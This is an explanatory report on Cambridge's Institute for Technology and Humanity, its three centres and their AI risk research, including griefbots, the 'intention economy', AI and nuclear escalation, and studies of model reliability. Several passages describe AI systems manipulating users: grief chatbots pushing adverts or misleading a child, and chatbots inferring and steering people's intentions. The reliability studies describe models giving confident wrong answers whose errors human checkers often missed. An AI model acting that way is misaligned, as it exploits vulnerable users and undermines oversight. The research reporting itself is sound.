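# Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and its research on AI risk

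## What is the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and who runs it?

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is a research and teaching institute of the University of Cambridge. Its staff study how new technologies change societies and what dangers they bring, and most of them work on artificial intelligence. ITH brings together three research centres, all older than the institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, while the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) develops AI, starting from human needs. ITH is small, with 53 people, including administrators, listed on its *People* page in May 2026.

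The University launched ITH on 21 November 2023 and put it in the School of Arts and Humanities, although its staff includes computer scientists and robotics experts. The University of Cambridge's announcement that day, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, gives the leaders' reasons for bringing the centres together. Anna Korhonen, who directs CHIA, complained that scientists and engineers had mostly kept AI development to themselves. Korhonen wanted people trained in the humanities and social sciences to take part, and wanted CHIA's engineers to be able to draw on the ethicists in the other two centres. Stephen Cave, the philosopher who became ITH's first director, argued that governments need research on where AI could be in five or ten years, because the technology may move on before rules written for today's AI take effect.

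AI risk was only part of the Institute's plan. The University promised major strands of work on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuses of generative AI and "emotion-enhanced AI", and listed current projects ranging from self-driving cars to the effect of volcanoes on global communications. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) is similarly broad, with speakers at the launch stressing technology's benefits as much as its harms.

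The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About* page uses the term "co-locating" for the centres, which seems more accurate than "merging" because each still has its own director, website and degrees.

### The three centres

The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Some accounts date it to 2015 instead because, according to CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers started work that September. Until then, CSER mostly worked to raise money and bring people together. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another Cambridge body, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), hosted it. A donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and staff time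 spent on grant applications.

CSER studies AI, biological risks, environmental risks and the general problem of managing extreme risks from technology. It played an early part in the field of AI safety when its staff helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter in which thousands of researchers supported work on safe and beneficial AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of its later funders, had given it over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the forum's entry on the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

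The current size of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is harder to determine. The centre gives its full-time team as fourteen on an undated page, but only two of the 27 academics on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's 2026 staff list are attached to CSER: S. M. Amadae, CSER's director, and Shahar Avin, an assistant research professor. CHIA has five and CFI has the other 20. The figure of fourteen is probably from an earlier year, and CSER lists several former senior research associates among its affiliates and alumni.

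CFI grew out of CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, developed the proposal there, and in December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded Cambridge £10 million for it. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained that the new centre would keep the safe long-term development of AI at its core but look beyond CSER's worries about catastrophe and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to issues such as autonomous weapons. Price led it with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy, and it had partner groups, or "spokes", at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* now lists only Imperial and Berkeley. The centre's research is still broad and now includes consciousness,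 feminist approaches to AI, automated warfare and the effects of AI on democracy.

The Leverhulme grant was for ten years. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, dates the launch to October 2016, so ten years from the launch ended in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote at the start that the aim was to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant, but Cambridge does not appear to have announced a successor of similar size. The Leverhulme Trust has meanwhile backed similar work at Durham, giving £10 million over ten years to a centre on AI and algorithms that the university announced in *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025). Cambridge is seeking philanthropic donors and company partners through its fundraising page for *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

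CFI, the largest part of ITH, was founded with a grant that has now reached the end of its planned term, which matters for estimating how much AI risk research Cambridge will produce in 2028. This doesn't mean CFI is about to close. Several of its staff hold university assistant professorships, which look more durable than posts on a single grant, at least one has a national research fellowship, and the centre teaches a growing number of students.

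CHIA is the youngest of the three. It was "newly established" in October 2023, a month before ITH opened, when Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reported that Google would be its first funding partner. Google's support included an unrestricted grant, which is money not tied to a particular project, and help with a postdoctoral fellowship. The National's *Google to fund new AI research centre at University of Cambridge* (2023) quotes Matt Brittin, then Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who hoped it would produce AI that is "bold, responsible" and useful. Google also builds some of the most capable AI models, so its funding is relevant when weighing CHIA's work, though little of Cambridge's writing on extreme risk comes from CHIA.

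CHIA's work is mostly engineering. One of its doctoral students has worked on software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. Korhonen wants language technology, which serves only a handful of languages well, to reach at least the next thousand. Some of the centre's researchers also work on AI safety.

In November 2026 the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with a science and policy centre at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), building on an existing research link. CHIA's *Cambridge's CHIA and Caltech's LCSSP strengthen collaboration on AI and society* (2026) describes plans for student exchanges and more joint research, but does not state a sum of money. The partners share an interest in how AI systems reach their decisions, and Caltech brings expertise in alignment, the problem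 of getting AI systems to do what people want.

### The Minderoo Centre is not part of ITH

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is not one of the Institute's centres, though people often list it as a fourth. The mistake is easy to make because the Minderoo Centre is also in Cambridge, works on AI governance, and was based at CRASSH, which hosted CSER in its early days and supported CFI's bid to Leverhulme. In 2025, the job site Jobijoba put the Minderoo Centre's name at the top of a reposted advertisement for a post at CFI.

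The University of Cambridge's *Humanising Our Digital Futures* names CSER, CFI and CHIA as the centres that make up ITH and does not mention the Minderoo Centre. In July 2026 the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026), a part of the University that works with businesses, announced a partnership with the Minderoo Centre. The partnership comes with a three-year, £3 million gift from the Minderoo Foundation. Gina Neff, the Minderoo Centre's executive director, hopes the partnership will help turn research into practice.

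### Who runs it

Cave was ITH's sole director when it launched. He now shares the job with Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Cave is also academic director of CFI, and Korhonen is also director of CHIA.

CSER has changed directors more often. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until July 2023, when Matthew Connelly arrived from Columbia University (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER new Director*, 2023). Connelly is a historian whose subjects include state secrecy. He thought secrecy was itself a danger, since AI developers cannot learn from the early history of nuclear weapons while so much of it is still classified. Columbia soon asked him back as vice dean for AI initiatives, and CSER advertised for a successor in late 2024.

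That advertisement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)*, offered the post for one year at first. The post could become permanent only if the centre's new master's course did well, and the duties included work "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

Amadae took over in March 2025. The institute's biography, *Sonja Amadae*, describes the new director as a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. ITH's staff list also gives Amadae's title as Professor of International and Global History, but this is probably a mistake, since that was Connelly's title at Columbia and nothing in the biography supports it. Amadae was still in charge in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge published a story on CSER's part in a new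 open course about nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the post is now permanent.

Cave remains CFI's academic director, and Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, became its executive director in 2026, as ITH announced in *Dr Rachel Adams*. Her appointment may be temporary. Jobijoba's *Research professor and executive director*, the repost that names the wrong centre, describes the job as one year of cover at three days a week from 1 January 2026, while Cave helps to run the institute. If Adams took the post on those terms, her appointment ends at the end of December 2026. CFI also lost an associate director, the philosopher Henry Shevlin, in May 2026, when Google DeepMind hired him to work on machine consciousness and on preparing for artificial general intelligence, as Varsity reported.

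Ramit Debnath, previously CHIA's deputy director, became its executive director under Korhonen in March 2026. His field is AI for climate and sustainability. The Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence's *CHIA Welcomes New Executive Director, Dr Ramit Debnath* (2026) describes the job as building partnerships and leading interdisciplinary projects, and the Caltech agreement eight months later fits that description.

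### Where the AI risk research comes from

Two research programmes produce most of the work on AI risk. AI: Futures and Responsibility, which CFI and CSER share, covers the long-term safety and governance of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it, and he stopped running CSER in 2023 to spend more time on those subjects. In CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, researchers compare the abilities of humans, other animals and machines, which has led them to ask what tests of AI actually measure.

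Some researchers have ties to both centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh appears on ITH's staff list under CFI and on CSER's team page among the alumni, with the title of programme director. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence, is listed as a CFI professor in one place and a CSER research affiliate in another. So when a newspaper credits a paper to "the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk", readers may learn more from the authors' names than from the centre's.

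A paper from ITH is evidence of what its authors think, rather than of the institute's position. ITH describes its mission in general terms, as exploring technological change and the "opportunities and challenges" that come with it. Its researchers do take sides, for instance on whether talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already does, but they publish under their own names, often with co-authors at other universities or in companies. Cambridge academics also disagree with one another in print. If several papers by different people reach the same conclusion, that still shows only that those people agree.

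The centres also teach, each in its own field. CFI runs a full-time MPhil (a one-year master's degree) in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, and a part-time master's in AI Ethics and Society for working professionals. CSER's MPhil is in Global Risk and Resilience, and CHIA's is in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. The University's current list, *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity*, adds three PhDs, one for each centre. CSER's MPhil matters most for the institute's future, judging by the advertisement for its director.

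### How to follow the work

ITH's own news is a poor guide to its research on AI risk. In August 2026 the front page of the Institute for Technology and Humanity had six items on it:

- a new project called Digital Ojar
- Korhonen's election to the British Academy
- the appointment of CFI members to a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act
- a new project called AI for Social Good
- a Digital Wellbeing Observatory
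- results from a project called SCORE

Only the EU item plainly concerns AI risk. AI for Social Good will help local councils spot risks in social housing earlier, according to the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence's *News* page. Older items on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's news list are mostly books, prizes and appointments. Six items cover more than three months, which is slow when AI companies release new models every few weeks.

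Readers can join CSER's mailing list at the foot of its news pages, though the centre does not say how often it sends emails. ITH's front page had no newsletter sign-up in August 2026. *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, an entry in the Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory, directs readers to LinkedIn instead. The centres' own news pages are more useful than the institute's. CHIA's, for example, featured a report on safety standards for AI toys in March 2026 and an article in the journal *Science* in August, and credited the researchers on both.

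The papers come out in journals, in conference proceedings and on preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. Searching there for papers by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo or Avin will turn up far more on AI risk than waiting for ITH to announce them.

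## What do its researchers count as an AI risk?

People who worry about AI disagree about which dangers to address first. Some want to address harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and leaks of private information. Others worry more that far more capable AI could cause human extinction. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists".

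Presentists complain that talk of extinction distracts from real problems. In the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety*, managing director Sarah Myers West objects that focusing on AI systems nobody has built yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon". Some futurists answer that extinction would be so bad that today's problems are small by comparison.

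ITH has people with both views. CSER's remit is closer to the futurists' view, while Cave, in remarks reported by OODA Loop, has called the media's fears of extinction "exaggerated" but added that careless use of AI could still harm society.

### Near-term and long-term

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the split was a mistake and that each side had reason to read the other's work. Cave was then at CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of CSER, nearly five years before ITH opened. Futurists, they said, should care about the policies, research directions and partnerships set up now, because these could shape what happens when AI is much more powerful. Presentists could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans.

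This is a good case for cooperation, but it doesn't help a funder with one grant to give, because connected problems can still compete for money.

A year later Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the labels themselves. Carina Prunkl was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone was at CFI, so this work also predates ITH. They found that people who say "near-term" or "long-term" are usually answering four separate questions at once:

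- **Capabilities:** is the worry about today's AI, or about much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** do the effects on society come now, or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** how large is the harm?

The answer to each question lies on a scale. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mix two of the questions in their definition, because they describe long-term concerns as also "less certain".

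This confusion can obscure what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

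The labels "presentist" and "futurist" also obscure the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI. Algorithms in use now might entrench inequality irreversibly, or gradually change what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on this area because others had neglected it. The area has since expanded to include "gradual disempowerment", the more alarming idea that a series of small advances in AI could add up to an existential risk. This idea does not fit either label in its old sense. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both cite work on it.

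Prunkl and Whittlestone did not expect better labels to end the dispute. The most extreme risks tend to be the least certain, so researchers often have to choose between them and better-understood problems. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Other disagreements are moral, such as whether people alive now have a stronger claim to help than people who might live later.

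### A chatbot that imitates a dead relative

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, is a study of chatbots that imitate the dead. Both researchers were at CFI, and they submitted the paper in 2023, four days before ITH launched.

Their method was design fiction, in which researchers invent plausible events and mock up the products involved, according to Popular Science's *AI ethicists warn of ‘digital hauntings’ from dead loved ones*. In one story, an adult uses a service to talk to a copy of a dead grandmother, who never agreed to it. When a premium trial runs out, the copy starts recommending a food delivery company in her voice. In another, a dying mother leaves a bot for her eight-year-old son. It comforts him at first, but then starts to suggest that they will soon meet in person. In the last, a parent secretly buys a twenty-year subscription.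 After the parent dies, one of the children ignores the bot and gets a barrage of emails from it. Another talks to it, ends up exhausted, and can't cancel because of the contract the parent signed.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish the "data donor", whose messages and recordings go into the bot, from the person who holds that data after the death and the person who talks to the bot. The person wronged in the grandmother's story is the donor, while in the subscription story it is the children, even though the donor was willing. They therefore want companies to get consent from both the donor and the people meant to use the bot. They also propose limiting the bots to adults, telling users clearly that they are talking to AI, and giving families a dignified way to retire a bot, perhaps with a digital funeral.

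The adults-only rule would have denied the boy in the story some comfort. Invented cases can't show how common these harms are or whether most users benefit. But the products are real, and in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, Nowaczyk-Basińska describes a market of start-ups based mostly in the United States. Polskie Radio (2025) reported in November that Hollanek still considered the industry largely unregulated.

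Griefbots are a near-term risk in terms of capabilities, since current language models are enough to build one. Their impacts are only partly near-term. An advert in a grandmother's voice hurts at once, but the effects on a child who grows up talking to a simulated parent could last for decades. The risk is moderately certain, because the technology exists but the evidence of harm in these stories is fictional. It is low on extremity, because a griefbot may seriously damage a family but does not threaten civilisation. Someone who cares most about extremity can reasonably give griefbots a low priority and still agree that they need rules.

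### The intention economy

*Beware the Intention Economy*, by Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, is about another product of ordinary AI. It was published in the Harvard Data Science Review on 30 December 2024. Penn is a historian of technology at CFI, and Chaudhary was a visiting scholar there at the time, according to Courthouse News.

Social media companies have long collected people's attention and sold it to advertisers. Chaudhary and Penn argue that a chatbot can collect something more valuable, because users tell it what they are planning and it can ask follow-up questions. A company could use the answers to predict what a user will want, and the chatbot could then steer the user towards one choice over another. Chaudhary and Penn expect companies eventually to sell these predictions, and the power to influence users, to whoever pays. In a passage reproduced in the forum thread *LLMs,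 Chatbots*, they borrow a phrase to describe the deepest kind of influence, which would change what people "want to want".

Their evidence covers the early steps better than the last one. They closely read technical and critical writing, including unpublished papers, and concluded that researchers are already exploring tools to infer, forecast and manipulate people's plans. A statement published by the University of Cambridge uses the stronger word "developed" instead of "explored".

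Chaudhary's example is CICERO, an AI agent from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy at a human level by working out what other players intend and persuading them to help it. He told SciTechDaily that selling people's desires was the "logical next step" for such companies. CICERO shows that AI can combine prediction with persuasion, but not that there is a market for the results. An agent that can infer players' intentions in Diplomacy, where everyone knows what they are trying to win, may also do much worse with someone choosing a holiday or a political party.

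The intention economy is a conditional forecast. Penn expects it to arrive "unless regulated", but also thinks the underlying technology need not be bad. If the forecast is right, the effects would go well beyond shopping. Penn lists free elections, a free press and fair competition among the things at stake.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Manipulation also comes up in the centres' work on catastrophe. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) asked how AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no one gave it control over launching the weapons. Avin was at CSER. Amadae, now CSER's director, did not yet hold that post, although an early CSER profile, *S. M. Amadae*, mentions the chapter as recent work.

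A nuclear deterrent has to let the right people detect an attack and respond to it, and must never let anyone else launch. Avin and Amadae were less worried about the core computers that do this, which militaries guard closely, than about the systems around them, where militaries are more likely to add AI. These include communications satellites, the simulators that planners use to test strategies, and the news that officials read.

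AI makes such systems harder to protect. One of the best ways to protect a computer is to cut it off from networks and limit what it can do, but an autonomous system needs many inputs and a wide range of functions. Developers also can't inspect what a machine learning model has learned as closely as they can rules written by hand. An attacker can design an input that reliably makes the model misread an image or take the wrong action, and in 2019 researchers had no robust fix.

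Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country might attack one as an ordinary military act, and its enemy might mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. This seems the most convincing scenario in the chapter because it requires only a misunderstanding.

Attackers can use AI too. Avin and Amadae imagine a country that searches procurement records to find out what software its rival's forces run, automatically looks for flaws in it, and hides its activity in normal network traffic. They also imagine a campaign to weaken support for nuclear forces within a rival country. People who fear risk would see stories about nuclear accidents, people who dislike public spending would see how much the forces cost, and potential recruits would be offered other jobs. Spies and propagandists did similar things in the Cold War, but AI would make them cheaper,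 faster and harder to trace.

The influence campaign relies on the same personal profiling that worries presentists when advertisers do it. This example supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's position better than their own general argument does, because the present harm is a step towards a possible catastrophe.

The chapter gives no probabilities, and much of the relevant information is secret. Avin and Amadae admit that a path from a hacked peripheral system to an unauthorised launch is hard to trace. AI has become much better at finding software flaws since 2019, so the threat from attackers now looks more serious. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, also writing from CSER, identified six ways military AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, and examined swarms of autonomous weapons as a separate possible catastrophe.

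Amadae has since put more weight on the people who make the decisions. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, from May 2026, she warns that leaders may have only about 15 minutes to respond to an apparent attack and might defer to an AI system. She adds that some AI systems tend to favour rapid escalation, though she doesn't name a study. Her main remedy is for citizens to understand nuclear weapons and demand more openness about them, and she thinks the hardest part is overcoming the feeling that nothing can change.

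Her next book takes this concern beyond nuclear weapons. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the book is about "computational tyranny", her term for the way digital media increasingly envelop people's communications and relationships. If AI weakens people's ability to reason and act together, it could make every other catastrophe harder to prevent. This worry is plausible, but it is much harder to test than a worry about a flaw in a satellite.

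### A criticism from inside the field

In December 2021, almost two years before ITH opened, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released a paper arguing that the whole field of existential risk had a weak foundation. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at CSER, the main British centres for existential risk. They republished the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: that technology could create beings with far better lives than ours, that the best future has the largest total of well-being, and that we have an overwhelming duty to protect this future. They traced the approach to Bostrom, who counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable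 life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that most people would agree.

Such huge imagined futures can also outweigh everything else in a calculation. In an example they take from Bostrom, there is a 1% chance of 10^54 future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would then save 10^32 expected lives, far more than the number of people alive today. The result depends on a guess about the distant future, but the arithmetic makes it look objective.

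Cremer and Kemp complained that the field ranked AI too high on too little evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord had named AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, while conceding that the case for it was the most speculative of the major risks in his book. Cremer and Kemp thought that researchers looking for a single cause of extinction would favour AI over climate change because less was known about AI, which made it easier to construct a complete story of how it could cause extinction. They preferred to ask how much something adds to the overall danger, given how vulnerable a society already is and how it might respond. Avin had earlier helped to develop one of the few alternatives they could cite, which classifies catastrophes by the critical systems they threaten, how they spread, and why people fail to stop them.

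They also asked why so many people who feared AI recommended building a safe version instead of stopping. They suspected that these people believed nobody can halt technology, and offered weather modification as a counterexample. After the United States tried to extend the monsoon as a weapon in Vietnam, a 1976 treaty banned hostile weather modification, and research into it seems to have declined.

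Critics replied that nobody needs techno-utopian beliefs to care about extinction. If 8 billion ordinary people could go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, with lifespans of 80 years, there would be 1,250 future generations. Even if each counted for only 1% as much as the present one, together they would matter more than twelve times as much as everyone alive now. This is a strong reply to the claim that the field's priorities depend on unusual values. But Cremer and Kemp had already accepted that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, so the disagreement is over outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent halt to technological progress.

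Other critics thought the paper treated Bostrom unfairly. The paper criticised him for considering extreme surveillance as a defence against dangerous technology, but he had discussed it as a response to a hypothesis he was unsure about, and had written at length about the dangers of surveillance. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, where readers might act on it.

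The sharpest exchange was about bans. Critics said the paper made stopping a technology sound simple, when AI research is spread over many countries and there is a lot of money in it. Cremer responded that the usual alternative, speeding up safe technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, had almost no peer-reviewed evidence behind it either. Both points seem right. The weather treaty shows that governments can sometimes stop a technology, but there was far less money in weather weapons than in AI.

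The criticism that the risk is speculative has held up less well. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp described the danger as coming from a kind of system "that has never been built", and AI has since moved much closer to such a system. Their question about how capable AI would lead to extinction is harder to dismiss, because the answers still rest mostly on argument.

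## How do they think AI systems should be tested?

Companies usually publish a new AI model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Most of these scores are averages, so they don't show users which tasks the model will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored 79.8% on a well-known American maths competition. A user with one easy and one very hard problem from that competition would have only that score to predict whether the model could solve each one.

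An average score also depends on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of one set of natural science questions right, but it would have scored below 40% if the set had contained many more of its hardest questions. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), benchmark answer keys also contain enough errors to hide real failures, and leading models of the time still got some elementary maths problems wrong.

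Hernández-Orallo and others around CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme want tests that let a user predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task.

### The 2024 reliability study

In September 2024, *Nature* published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues from Valencia and Cambridge, including Hernández-Orallo. They tested OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM model families. The GPT models ranged from an early version of GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all*.

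The team asked thousands of questions of five kinds: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and transforming information, such as putting a list into alphabetical order. They ranked the questions by how hard they seem to people, to check whether models fail where a person would expect them to. They then sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning that the model did not really answer (Desmarais, 2024, *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*).

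Larger models got more questions right, but most of the gain was on hard questions. They still made mistakes on easy ones, so users couldn't simply trust them at any level of difficulty. Landymore reports in *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds* that none of the LLaMA models reached 60% even on the easiest questions.

Newer models also avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided far fewer than GPT-3.5, so right and wrong answers could both become more common. People tend to hold back more as questions get harder, but the models did not, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The researchers also found that a prompt wording that worked well on hard questions could fail on simple ones.

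To test whether people could catch the errors, the researchers asked volunteers to judge the models' answers and allowed them to say they were unsure. The volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right. Hernández-Orallo's conclusion that "humans are not able to supervise these models" goes further than this result, because the volunteers did not accept most of the errors. They were also not experts, as an outside researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) pointed out.

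Another of those researchers, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, doubted that many people use chatbots to solve anagrams or add numbers. Pablo Haya Coll objected that the models dated from 2023. He had tried some of the paper's examples by hand on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and found it clearly better than GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-preview and three other newer models. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned the letters "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models worked for over 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The examples, which the team calls anecdotal, show that the faults persisted in newer models but not how common they were.

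### Do later models have the same faults?

Models still change their answers when questions are reworded, but they have become less sensitive to wording, a better trend than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that larger versions of the Chinese model Qwen 3, tested in six sizes, answered reworded questions more consistently. Reasoning at length also helped, but many answers still changed with the wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 was the most reliable model tested, but subtle changes to the instructions still lowered its score by 18.3%.

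Models are still poor at recognising what they can't do. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four models, all at least a year old by then, reliably refused maths questions that lacked essential information, but not those with an impossible premise. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings had little relation to whether they succeeded. A misleading detail hurt their performance most on tasks they had rated as easy.

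The same gap appears in AI agents, which use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks with many steps. *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* describes tests of agents built on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 18 months. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded instructions and found that capability had risen quickly while reliability had improved only modestly.

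None of these experiments repeats the 2024 study on today's strongest models. Together they suggest that reliability is improving but lags behind capability. That conclusion is milder than "less reliable", but if it is right, users still cannot tell in advance which answers to check.

### Rating the tasks as well as the models

*General Scales* is an attempt to solve this problem. Lexin Zhou is the first author of both this paper and the 2024 study, and seven of the preprint's 25 authors gave CFI as an affiliation. The team posted the preprint in March 2025, and Nature published the paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). They call the method ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels".

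Zhou and colleagues first wrote 18 scales for rating questions, each for one thing a question can demand of whoever answers it. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a written description and three examples for every level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers.

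A nineteenth rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%, because a random guess fails three times in four.

The team took 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, covering 63 tasks. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the questions, because rating them all by hand would have been slow and expensive. They then gave the questions to 15 language models.

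To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. They then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3, so the model should get about half of the questions right at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Adding more hard questions to the test would change its average score but should leave this number about the same.

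An invented example shows the advantage over an average. Suppose half the questions in a test demand only logic and the other half demand only medical knowledge, all at level 4. Suppose too that a model with ability *a* answers a question of level *d* correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), a simple logistic curve.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in logic | 5 | 3 |
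| Ability in medical knowledge | 3 | 5 |
| Success on the logic questions | 73% | 27% |
| Success on the medical questions | 27% | 73% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted success on a new medical question at level 5 | 12% | 50% |

A hospital comparing average scores would see no difference between the models. The ability profiles would show that Model A is nearly useless for the hospital's hardest medical questions and that Model B is right only half the time.

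Real questions mix many demands, so Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a separate program for each model, called an assessor. Each assessor is a random forest, a standard machine learning method that combines many decision trees. They trained each one on the 19 ratings of each question and the model's record of success, to estimate the chance that the model will get a new question right.

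They measured the predictions with AUROC, the probability that the assessor gave a question the model got right a better chance than one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect assessor 1. They compared ADeLe with a Llama model they had trained to predict success from the text of the questions, and with a simpler method that turns the words into numbers. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

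| What the assessor had to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained Llama model | Words as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks it had seen | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe's advantage grows as the questions get less familiar, which is when predictions are most useful. Once the ratings existed, training an assessor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the Llama model. But a score of 0.75 is far from certainty, and the score on unseen benchmarks was only 0.71 for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models.

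Microsoft, one of the partners in the work, says in its account, *ADeLe*, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy". This looks like a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC, which was 0.88 on tasks the assessor had seen and 0.83 on unseen benchmarks. AUROC is different from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. Because o1 got 84% of all the questions right, always predicting success for it would have been correct 84% of the time.

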